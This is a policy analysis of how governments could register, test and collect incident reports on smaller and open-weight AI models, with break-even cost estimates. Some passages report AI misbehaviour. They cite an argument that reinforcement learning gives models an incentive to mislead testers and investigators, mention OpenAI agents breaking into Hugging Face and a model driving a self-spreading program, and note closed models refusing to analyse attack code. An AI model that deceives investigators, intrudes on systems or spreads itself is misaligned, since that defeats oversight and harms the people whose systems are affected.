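Several researchers proposed a national registry of large AI models in 2023. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give governments much the same details of training runs as Belfield lists. Developers would also report near misses and share them, along with their test results, with outside experts and other participating developers.

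That list is for frontier developers. For a small model, a regulator could ask for much less, such as a contact name, the approximate training compute, the kind of training data, the model it was built on and where people can find it. Officials would then at least know whom to call if the model caused trouble.

Registration depends on developers reporting honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own compute figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. An honest developer may also be unsure what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek put the model's direct cost at less than $6 million, but this left out a reasoning model whose outputs helped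 train V3.

Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, including abandoned training runs and any larger model used for distillation. Developers would have to itemise the total in a report that an auditor could check. They could leave out work that only makes a model safer, so the rule would not discourage it.

Casper and colleagues would also not count the compute used to train models that a developer downloads for free, partly because it is often impossible to trace. A company that fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 with 1% of its original compute would therefore report only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the EU's lower threshold, although the resulting model might be as capable as V3 or better. Casper and colleagues reply that the downloaded model's abilities are already available to everyone. That is a fair answer if the fine-tuning adds little, but not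 if it gives the model a dangerous new skill.

A registry would mostly contain models from developers who had nothing to hide. A developer who wanted to avoid attention could choose not to register, and officials would need another source of information to notice.

### Reports from cloud providers

Most developers of large models rent or own thousands of chips in data centres. To bill customers, cloud providers already record which chips each one uses, for how long and how the chips are connected. Ansari rates monitoring based on these records as possible today. He also cites research in which software told AI training apart from other work with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested this software on customers trying to disguise their training.

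A provider could add up each customer's chip-hours and alert the regulator when the total approached a threshold. This works well for very large runs. Suppose that an Nvidia H100 performs 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at full speed and that a training run achieves 40% of that. The chips needed for a month-long run would then be:

| Training compute | H100 chips in use for a month |
|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | About 100,000 |
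| 10^25 FLOP | About 10,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | About 100 |

Very few customers rent 100,000 chips, but many businesses and universities could have reason to rent 100. They might be training a model above the threshold, training ten smaller ones, running a finished model for customers or simulating the weather. A regulator can't distinguish between these uses by chip-hours alone, and many harmful uses of a finished model need no more compute than ordinary ones.

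President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also called for reports on computing clusters, but only those that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had very fast internal networks. Reaching that speed takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, depending on the numerical precision used. A cluster just below the threshold could complete a training run of 10^23 FLOP in less than an hour. The rule would therefore have helped a regulator find sites capable of training frontier models, but it would have been almost no help in finding smaller models.

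Customers can also split a run between providers or use their own chips. Identity checks on customers, like those banks carry out, would make splitting harder if providers shared the results, but would not help with privately owned hardware. Small runs are also hard to detect from electricity use. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, a language model that took about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, used around 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, while a large AI data centre draws hundreds of megawatts. Fine-tuning a small open-weight model on a home computer would not show up in any of these records.

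### Duties on hosting sites

A hosting site can see every public model it stores, including those trained in other countries or on private hardware. It has the uploader's account details, the files, the download count and usually a label naming the model the upload was built on. The American and European AI laws described so far require reports from developers, not from these sites.

A law could require sites to collect working contact details for each uploader, keep records of removed models and tell a regulator when someone uploads a model in a sensitive field. Larger sites could do much of this automatically. They would find it harder to judge whether a model is dangerous, because a file of parameters looks much the same whatever the model can do.

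The number of models matters less if a regulator cares only about those that people use. Hugging Face (2026) found that the 200 most downloaded models made up 49.6% of all downloads. The AI Wire reported that by August, about 44,000 repositories (1.5% of the total) accounted for 99.2% of downloads. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* gives the same shares.

Download counts are a poor guide to danger, partly because a criminal needs to download a model only once. The AI Wire reports that all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts text into numbers so that software can search it, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Automated systems fetch it repeatedly. More than half of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none is from 2026. Models with more than 100 billion parameters include the most capable open-weight models but account for only 1% of all-time downloads.

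Hosting duties would not cover closed or unpublished models, and strict duties would push some uploaders to use sites abroad or share files directly. Even so, a site's records would be the best starting point for most small open-weight models, because no other single organisation has the same information.

### Lower thresholds for particular fields

Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for biology, where specialised models need less compute. It covered any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP on mainly biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. The threshold lapsed with the rest of the order on January 20, 2025.

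Evo 2 shows the difference that such a threshold can make. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released this model of genetic sequences in February 2025. It has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion units of genetic data. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, the training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 22 times the order's biology threshold but less than a quarter of the EU's upper threshold. If the order had stayed in force for another month, its biology rule would have covered Evo 2, which fell below all the general thresholds for severe risk.

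A field-specific compute threshold can let a regulator look at much smaller models without asking every chatbot developer to report. But like any compute threshold, it will become outdated as researchers learn to do the same work with less compute. It can also miss a small model trained on data about dangerous viruses, which could be a greater concern than a large one trained on plant data.

The word "mainly" also left a gap. If a developer used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model on text and genetic data, and a fifth of the data was genetic, about 10^24 FLOP would have gone into training on the genetic data. This is ten times the biology threshold, but the order would not have covered the model. A better rule might count only the compute spent on biological data, whatever else the model was trained on.

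The approach is harder to apply to other harms. Cyberattack skills come largely from general coding ability, so a lower threshold for "cyber models" would cover most coding assistants. Image generators that can make fake sexual images may take less than 10^23 FLOP to train. A rule for these generators would have to depend on what the model does, with no minimum compute.

| Way of finding models | What it does best | What it misses |
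|---|---|---|
| Developer registration | Gives details that only the developer knows, possibly before release | Developers who don't know about the rule or ignore it |
| Cloud-provider reports | Finds very large training runs without relying on the developer | Small runs, split runs, private hardware and most fine-tuning |
| Hosting-site duties | Finds public open-weight models of any size | Closed and unpublished models, and files shared elsewhere |
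| Field-specific thresholds | Select small models in a field with severe risks | Mixed models, and fields without a clear type of data |

The last of these only determines which models must be reported, so a regulator would still need one of the others to find them. For biology models, a regulator could combine registration with hosting-site records, then ask about any model that appeared on a site but not in the registry.

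### Who is responsible for a model?

To test a closed model, a regulator can usually go to the company that sells access to it. With an open-weight model, several parties may be involved. One company might train it, a second fine-tune it, a hobbyist compress it to run on a laptop, and someone else put it in an app, and each may be in a different country.

This is now the normal way to use open-weight models. Hugging Face reports that developers with no link to a company or university accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Many of them adapt or repackage other people's models. The AI Wire reports that most American releases with more than 100 billion parameters in 2026 were built on Chinese models. In such a case, a US regulator could easily contact the American company, but only the Chinese developer would know how it had trained the original model.

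Hosting sites can't always identify which models descend from which. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that developers had made more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models, but Hugging Face counted 151,448, according to Constellation Research. Part of the difference may come from how people label their uploads. In March, Hugging Face had counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag.

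The EU's one-third rule for modifiers does little here, because under it nobody has a provider's duties for what an ordinary fine-tuner adds. For small models, regulators could require the uploader to answer questions and the hosting site to remove the model if the uploader can't be reached, as may happen when the uploader is anonymous.

### Deciding which models to test

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when dangerous models are rare. As an invented example, suppose a regulator has a list of 5,000 models, of which 5 are dangerous. Its test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

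On average, the test would catch 4.5 of the 5 dangerous models (5 × 0.9) and wrongly flag about 250 of the 4,995 harmless ones (4,995 × 0.05). Fewer than 2% of the flagged models would be dangerous, so officials would have to investigate more than 50 models to find each dangerous one.

In general, if a share p of the models is dangerous, the test catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of flagged models that are really dangerous is:

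p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The result is so low because p is only 0.001. The regulator can raise the result by making the test more accurate or by testing a group in which dangerous models are more common. The table compares three ways of choosing such a group. The number of dangerous models in each group is also invented.

| Models tested | Number tested | Dangerous models among them | Caught on average | False alarms | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
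|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,000 | 5 | 4.5 | 250 | 2% |
| Most downloaded | 500 | 1 | 0.9 | 25 | 3% |
| Risky specialisation | 200 | 2 | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |
| Highest general scores | 300 | 3 | 2.7 | 15 | 15% |
| Risky specialisation or high score | 450 | 4 | 3.6 | 22 | 14% |

Choosing by downloads cuts the work tenfold but misses most of the dangerous models. It would still help with harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad advice from a popular chatbot. The other two filters do much better in this example because they are more closely related to what makes a model dangerous. Filtering by general score finds models that may be able to carry out a cyberattack, and filtering by specialisation finds biology models that score badly on general tests. Using both, the regulator would test 9% of the models and catch 80% as many dangerous ones as it would by testing them all.

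How well this works depends on whether the regulator can get the information each filter needs. Download counts are available from hosting sites. General benchmark scores are available for well-known models, but officials would have to run a cheap benchmark on many others. To tell whether a model is specialised, they would usually have to rely on what the developer says about the training data, and someone building a harmful model may not disclose it.

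A second test of the flagged models could remove more false alarms. If its errors were independent of the first test's, it would leave about 12 false alarms and 4 true ones from the full list of 5,000. Real tests often share the same weaknesses, so the second may well misjudge the same models as the first.

A lower threshold also produces more false alarms. With the same 5% error rate, testing the 55 models that Epoch AI placed above or near 10^25 FLOP would produce at most 3. Testing the 324 above 10^23 would produce up to 16, and testing every model on Hugging Face would produce nearly 150,000.

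### Running the tests

A regulator can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone. For a closed model, it needs access from the developer. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models in some circumstances, for example if a provider's documents don't give enough information to judge whether the provider is complying. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code. The AI Office could not use this power on a model that the Act does not cover, such as one used only for research.

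For a simple test, finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than paying for computing. At AISI's costs for its simulated network attack, ten attempts for each of 5,000 models would cost about $60,000 if every model cost as much to run as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or $2.3 million if every model cost as much as GLM-5.2. Staff have to get each model working, give it suitable tools and check whether a bad result means that the model lacks a skill or that the test was badly set up. Testing a biology model may also require specialists who understand its output.

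Officials could use other AI models for part of this work, although safeguards can make those models refuse. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's staff asked leading closed models to analyse the attack code, and the models refused. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

Tests also take time. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model usually peaks soon after release and lasts about six weeks on average. If a regulator took three months to choose, test and investigate a model, most people who were going to try it would already have done so. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so the result would mainly help companies and governments prepare their defences.

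### Testing again after a change

In the first seven months of 2026, people added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives to Hugging Face every day, according to theCUBE Research. A regulator could not test them all, and most don't need testing. The AI Wire counts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. These are mainly compressed copies, and compression may change a model's behaviour somewhat but is unlikely to add a dangerous skill.

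Fine-tuning is harder to deal with. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. That compute threshold is about nine times what DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that amount.

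Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead of each variant, since closely related models often, but not always, behave alike. To do this, a regulator could modify the original model as a determined user might, by removing its safeguards, fine-tuning it a little on the skill being tested and giving it good tools. Testing the modified model would give a reasonable estimate of what most of the original's derivatives could do, so the regulator would not need to test those separately.

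This would not work for a derivative that learned something substantially new, for example from a large set of virus data. That derivative would need its own test. Whoever did the extra training would have to report the new data, even if the training used little compute, because the original developer probably would not know about it.

### China's filing system

China already has a system that covers smaller models. Its interim rules for generative AI services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which in practice includes most public chatbots. Because these requirements depend on the public service, they apply regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

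The provider applies to its provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and that office passes the application to the national office. The provider submits a safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials can also try the service themselves.

A technical standard from 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, requires the provider to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk. The provider tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions. The 5% limit discourages providers from passing the first two tests with a model that refuses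 almost everything.

The regulator had listed 346 services by the end of March 2025 and more than 600 by that November. It has a simpler registration process for apps that use a model that has already completed full registration. This is a practical way to handle derivatives, at least when an app connects to the original model without altering it.

The government built the system mainly to control what the public can read. The first group of risks in the standard concerns content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. Other risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy and commercial wrongdoing. The tests concentrate on the model's answers rather than on what a skilled user could make it do, so a model could pass by refusing political questions and still be good at finding software flaws.

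The Chinese system shows that a government can process hundreds of filings without a compute threshold, if providers do most of the testing and must finish it before they can legally launch. That approach would be harder to apply to models that can be used without a public launch. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they leave out most unpublished models. They also give officials little control over a model that someone downloads and runs privately.

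Some Chinese scholars have proposed going further. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites their 2024 draft of a broader AI law, which has not been enacted but would single out foundation models that reach a certain level of compute, parameters or use.

### Proposals to monitor mid-sized training runs internationally

A national regulator can't inspect a training run in another country. The most detailed proposal for monitoring mid-sized runs across borders is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in November 2025. MIRI is a US non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to build AI much smarter than people.

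The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and accept monitoring. The draft would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the maximum for a new model, so the draft would ban training another model like it. The limits are low because the team wants to prevent a capability from ever appearing, including through better algorithms, whereas the EU and state laws are meant to make developers manage the risks of models they are free to build.

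To make cheating harder, countries would have to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a facility that inspectors could monitor. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations, six months for 10^23 and five years for 10^24. An unmonitored group could therefore train a small model in secret, but it would need far more chips or much more time to train one large enough to be banned.

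Finding such small clusters would be very difficult. Sixteen H100s together draw about 11 kilowatts and fit in one or two server racks, so neither satellite images nor electricity bills would reliably reveal them. Inspectors would have to track the chips from the factory, and many are already in private hands. Ansari finds that the technologies best suited to verifying a treaty, such as meters inside the chips that count operations, are the least developed. He cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Until then, an agreement would depend mostly on declarations, chip records, inspections and people willing to report violations.

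## Who would report incidents that involve smaller models?

A regulator doesn't need a list of every small model if someone tells it when one causes harm. Registration requires officials to decide in advance which models matter, whereas an incident report begins with an event, such as a fraud or a deleted database, and officials ask about the model afterwards. Incident reporting can therefore cover any model, including one that its developer never registered or released. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that reports from developers and users would help governments judge whether further rules are worth their cost.

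Incident reports come late, but reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, can warn officials before anyone gets hurt. Small companies currently have little reason to report near misses.

### A proposal to extend New York's law

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), an October memo from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argues that New York's RAISE Act leaves the state unable to monitor the risks of open models and AI agents. According to the memo, hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, half of the agents people downloaded could work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could do things like browse the web or control a computer. Matias and Zhang were less worried by the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face than by the Toronto experiment in which a freely available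 model drove a self-spreading program.

Their main objection to a compute threshold is that it can't account for agents. They would judge risk by how much an agent does without human approval, the setting it works in and the tools it can use. By that standard, an agent with a weak model and the password to a hospital's records could be a greater concern than a strong model that only answers questions. Access to tools is a better test for deciding which incidents to report than for deciding which agents require reports before any incident, because most agents will never cause a serious one.

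Matias and Zhang also want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with it. They call for standards for incident reports and for the analysis that follows, cheaper ways to report, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. Their summary of the act mentions a cost test that the act's final version dropped, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

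### What each party knows about an incident

Suppose a New York firm with ten employees sells an AI agent that maintains databases. The firm built it on an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, which it downloaded from a hosting site. A payroll company gives the agent access to its servers and asks it to clear out old files. The agent misreads an error message, deletes the current payment records and then deletes the backups. Several thousand employees of the payroll company's clients are paid a week late.

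Nobody in this invented case would have to report the event under the three state AI laws. The model is below the threshold, and the firm only downloaded it and has never trained a frontier model. Even if the model were a frontier model, the event would not be a critical safety incident, because nobody died or was injured and the loss was far below $1 billion.

The table shows what each party would know, and what the EU's AI Act would require if the same thing happened in Europe.

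| Party | What it knows | What it probably doesn't know | Duty under the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | How it trained and tested the model | That the firm uses the model | Report serious incidents, but only for an upper-tier model |
| Hosting site | Who uploaded the model and how often people downloaded it | What anyone did with it | None |
| Firm that built the agent | The agent's instructions, tools and software, and any logs it kept | Why the model made the mistake | Report serious incidents, but only for a high-risk system |
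| Payroll company | What the agent deleted, what access it had and what the repairs cost | Which model the agent uses | Tell the firm, but only for a high-risk system |
| Unpaid workers | That their wages were late | That an AI agent was involved | None |

European privacy law might still require the payroll company to report the incident, because it treats the accidental loss of personal data as a breach. But the report would go to a privacy regulator and would not have to mention AI.

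No single party sees all the signs of an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem, since the signs may be spread among cloud providers, developers and the companies that use their models. It cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A reporting system that relied on developers' own monitoring would therefore miss many incidents, even for closed models.

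Regulators have dealt with long supply chains before. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews incident reporting in nine US industries. For pesticides, reports come from farm workers, doctors, hospitals, laboratories and poison control centres, because someone far from the farm may be the first to notice the harm.

A reporting duty could cover the whole chain without requiring five full reports on the payroll incident. The firm could file the main report because it has the most information, and the payroll company could report directly if the firm didn't. The model's developer would only have to answer questions. If the fault were in the model, the hosting site could post a warning for the model's other users, which might prevent more harm than anything the regulator did about the original firm.

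### Where people can report incidents now

The EU's main reporting channel depends on how an AI system is used, not on its training compute. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice issued with draft guidance, explains that providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities under Article 73. High-risk uses include critical infrastructure, recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education. The payroll agent probably would not count as high-risk, but an agent that helped run a city's water supply probably would. If the same firm sold such an agent, it would have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption. The deadlines for a death and for other serious harm match those in the Code of Practice.

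These duties have not started. The EU has postponed the rules for these high-risk uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to *EU AI Omnibus*. The law firm Hunton reports that the draft guidance lists misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions. Providers must report these only if they lead to serious harm, so they don't have to report near misses. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that nobody has a mandate to combine the reports or share them with the public.

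Starting in January 2027, New York will let members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), which the RAISE Act created. The act defines these incidents almost entirely in terms of frontier models, so the channel will cover few incidents that involve smaller models. If an unpaid worker reported the payroll incident, for example, it would not qualify.

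DIGIT also does not have to review the public's reports. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), it "shall" review reports from frontier developers but "may" review those from the public. Its yearly summary, which starts in 2028, must cover the incidents it has reviewed, so it can leave out any public report it has not reviewed. Outsiders could not easily check what was left out, because the reports are exempt from public records requests.

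DIGIT could improve this a little on its own. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) reproduces a clause that lets DIGIT consider additional reporting requirements. But its rules must implement the existing act, so the legislature would probably have to act to impose a reporting duty on a firm that has never trained a frontier model.

China's rules do apply to smaller models. Wei and Heim write that providers of generative AI services there must give users a way to report problems and must tell the government about illegal content. These requirements cover a chatbot's text much better than an agent's actions, such as changes to a database.

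Voluntary databases accept the widest range of incidents. Volunteers send news articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, whose editors decide what to include. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news stories. The counts in the table come from Mengesha and colleagues.

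| Channel | Does it cover smaller models? | Does it cover near misses? | Reports so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU reports on high-risk systems | Yes, in high-risk uses | No | None; the duty starts in December 2027 |
| New York's public channel | Almost never | Only some cases of deception by a model | None; it opens in January 2027 |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Yes | 1,460 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Yes | Yes, as "hazards" | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

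Just 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most of these contributors read about an incident and pass on the article, so the database depends on what journalists choose to cover. Both databases contain more sudden, dramatic events reported in English than slow or widespread harms.

The payroll incident would appear in either database only if someone noticed the harm, recognised that AI caused it, recorded it and told an outsider, and the database then picked up the story. The payroll company would have good reason to blame a "technical fault", which would keep the incident out of both.

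The counts are also a poor measure of how much harm occurs. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, but estimated that these represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 conversations. Some entries described one person, while others summarised a company's figures for a whole population of users. The number of entries can also rise because more people are using AI or because journalists are paying more attention.

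### What persuades people to report near misses

AI has no widely used system for reporting near misses, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Aviation in the United States has had one since 1975, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who almost lands on the wrong runway can send a report to NASA, which runs the system and removes details that identify the pilot. With some exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, can't use the report to punish anyone.

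The system has received more than two million reports, or roughly 40,000 a year, and they have revealed hazards that other sources did not. Wei and Heim attribute its success to confidentiality, protection from punishment and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. It also helps that NASA does not regulate airlines.

These features are not always enough. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 US railway companies took part. Some of these companies left because they thought it was ineffective.

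AI may be more like the railways than aviation. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help the FAA run another of its voluntary schemes, but AI companies have almost no unions. An aviation incident stays within one industry, while a general-purpose model can cause harm in a bank, a school or a hospital. A relationship as close as the FAA's with the airlines might also be undesirable in AI, because the regulator could end up serving the companies it oversees.

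Smaller models make it even harder to get useful reports. A promise of protection from punishment is valuable to a pilot who could lose a licence, but it would be worth little to the owner of the ten-person firm, who has no such licence and currently faces no penalty under the AI laws. A pilot also usually understands what happened, while the firm may not know why its agent deleted the records.

Companies report when the law requires it. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in a central US Food and Drug Administration database come from manufacturers that are legally required to report. Requiring firms to report serious harm would therefore probably produce far more reports than inviting them to.

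### Too many trivial reports

Near misses can greatly outnumber harmful events. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate is up to 300 near misses for each harmful event. At that ratio, a country with 200 serious AI incidents a year could have 60,000 near misses, 1.5 times the yearly average in aviation reporting. That would probably be too many for a new state agency to handle, though a well-staffed office could manage it.

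Most industries deal with this by requiring reports only of severe harm and accepting voluntary reports of lesser events. The rules need to define precisely which events must be reported. When US car makers faced unclear rules about which defect documents to hand over, some denied that known faults were related to safety. State laws exempted thefts of encrypted data from reporting, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the decryption key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

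The reporting form can also affect which incidents get reported. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Some required only 4 answers and others up to 20, and a researcher who found a flaw in several companies' models often had to complete a separate form for each company.

Longpre and colleagues built a single form with six required questions. Early answers determine which further questions appear, and the reporter can send the result to several developers, databases and security organisations at once. Staff from Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked with them on it. The form is close to the easier reporting that Matias and Zhang want. It will also attract more trivial reports, so the early questions have to separate urgent cases from the rest. The form doesn't oblige anyone who receives a report to act on it.

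Governments can also require unnecessary reports. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements for cybersecurity, some of which overlap. The EU has a similar problem, and according to Digital Policy Alert, the EU's draft guidance is meant to clarify how AI reports fit with those already required for cybersecurity, finance and critical infrastructure. A small firm is more likely to comply if one report satisfies every agency.

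### Fear of liability and conflicts of interest

A company that reports an incident may give its customers evidence for a lawsuit. In a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains documents from the other. Some companies keep fewer records because they fear a court will see them. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act also gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

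New York protects reports from public records requests but offers little protection from lawsuits. The act gives private individuals no right to sue, as IRMI notes, but it preserves any rights they have under other laws.

Legislators could stop courts from accepting the firm's report as evidence while still letting the payroll company sue using its own records. They could also penalise firms that fail to report serious harm. Holding firms accountable for reporting can reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite research finding that complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general.

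Collecting both required reports of serious harm and voluntary reports of near misses through one system is hard, because people who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer information. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need two systems. The regulator could receive the required reports, and an agency with no power to punish could collect the voluntary ones.

Employees and outsiders may report incidents that a company would not, but only 3 of the 12 channels that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow anonymous reports. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that New York's act adds no whistleblower protections, probably because existing state law may already apply.

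A company also has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own agent. One possible answer is a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents but regulates nobody, so it has no earlier decisions of its own to defend. New York has announced a centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital. If the centre also investigated incidents, it would need to disclose its donors and keep them out of cases that involved their own products.

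### Tracing an incident to a model

An investigator first has to know which model was running. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms record little more than the model's name, although a company may sell several versions through many products. Open-weight models are even harder to identify. The payroll agent might use a compressed copy of a fine-tuned version, uploaded by someone who left no contact details.

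*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that each report identify the exact model and system version and include the settings needed to reconstruct the event. Developers and the companies that use their models should also log changes, including those to the software around the model. In severe cases, investigators may need secure access to the system itself.

A firm that uses an open-weight model can keep the exact file, and an investigator can run it again years later. By then, the developer of a closed model may have replaced it. The firm could also record the file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, which the hosting site could compare with its own records. If the firm had changed the model, it would also need the original's fingerprint.

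Even then, the model may not be the main cause. The payroll agent misread an error message, but the payroll company had also given it permission to delete the backups. A more capable model might have made the same mistake less often, and a rule against deleting backups would have prevented the loss with any model.

Investigators can't settle the question by asking the agent. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that no method reliably minimises this incentive. The strength of the incentive presumably depends on what behaviour the training rewards. However strong it is, logs of the agent's actions are better evidence than its explanation.

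The existing report forms would collect very different information about this case. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's draft form concentrates on identifying the product, for example by its serial number and software version. The OECD's framework covers how much autonomy the system had, how people were using it and whether several systems interacted. Those details would be more useful for understanding the payroll incident, and they match the risk criteria that Matias and Zhang propose. However, the Commission's form is better suited to a small firm in one respect, because the firm needs to give only a likely cause at first and can leave the full explanation to a later report.

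## When would the benefits of monitoring exceed its costs?

Monitoring costs money even when nothing goes wrong, because developers spend time on reports and an agency pays people to read them. The benefit depends partly on how often the models cause serious harm, and nobody knows that rate for smaller models. A government can still work out how common serious harm would have to be for the benefits to exceed the costs, then judge whether that rate is plausible.

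### The break-even rate

A scheme's yearly net benefit is roughly:

R × d × m × L − (N × c + A)

The first part is the benefit, where R is the number of serious events a year involving models the scheme covers, d is the share of those events that monitoring reveals in time, m is the share of the harm that people then avert, and L is the loss per event. The second part is the cost, where N is the number of models or reports, c is what each one costs the developer, and A is the agency's yearly cost.

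The scheme breaks even when the two parts are equal, which happens when:

R = (N × c + A) / (d × m × L)

The table applies this to three hypothetical schemes, with an assumed loss of $1 billion per event, the property damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

| Scheme | N × c | A | d | m | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring ten frontier models (above 10^26 FLOP), at $1 million each | $10 million | $10 million | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 events a year |
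| Registering 5,000 smaller models, at $20,000 each | $100 million | $50 million | 0.1 | 0.2 | 7.5 events a year |
| Handling 200 incident reports, at $5,000 each | $1 million | $5 million | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 events a year |

Registration costs $150 million a year and averts $20 million of harm per event (0.1 × 0.2 × $1 billion), so it breaks even at 7.5 events a year, or about one every seven weeks. The other two schemes break even at only one event every ten years.

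R and L are multiplied together, so the same results apply to a larger number of smaller losses. Frontier monitoring and incident reporting each break even when the models they cover cause $100 million of serious harm a year. Registration breaks even at $7.5 billion a year, more than twice what American businesses lost to email fraud in 2023.

Two schemes with the same break-even rate can differ in value, because R may differ between them. Ten frontier models might cause a serious event more or less often than all the models that an incident rule covers. Most of the 200 incident reports would describe minor events, and the benefit would come from the few that warned of a serious event before it had done its full damage.

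### Which assumptions decide the result

The next table changes the assumptions and gives the new break-even rate in events a year.

| Change | Ten frontier models | 5,000 smaller models | 200 incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 7.5 | 0.1 |
| Half the cost per model or report | 0.075 | 5 | 0.09 |
| Half the agency's cost | 0.075 | 6.3 | 0.06 |
| Half the share of events revealed (d) | 0.2 | 15 | 0.2 |
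| A third of both d and m | 0.9 | 68 | 0.9 |
| Ten times the loss per event | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

An error in d, m or L changes the result proportionally, and errors in several of them multiply. An error in the cost of a report matters less because it is only part of the total. For example, if software made incident reports free, that scheme's break-even rate would fall only from 0.1 to 0.08. d and m are also the hardest to estimate in advance.

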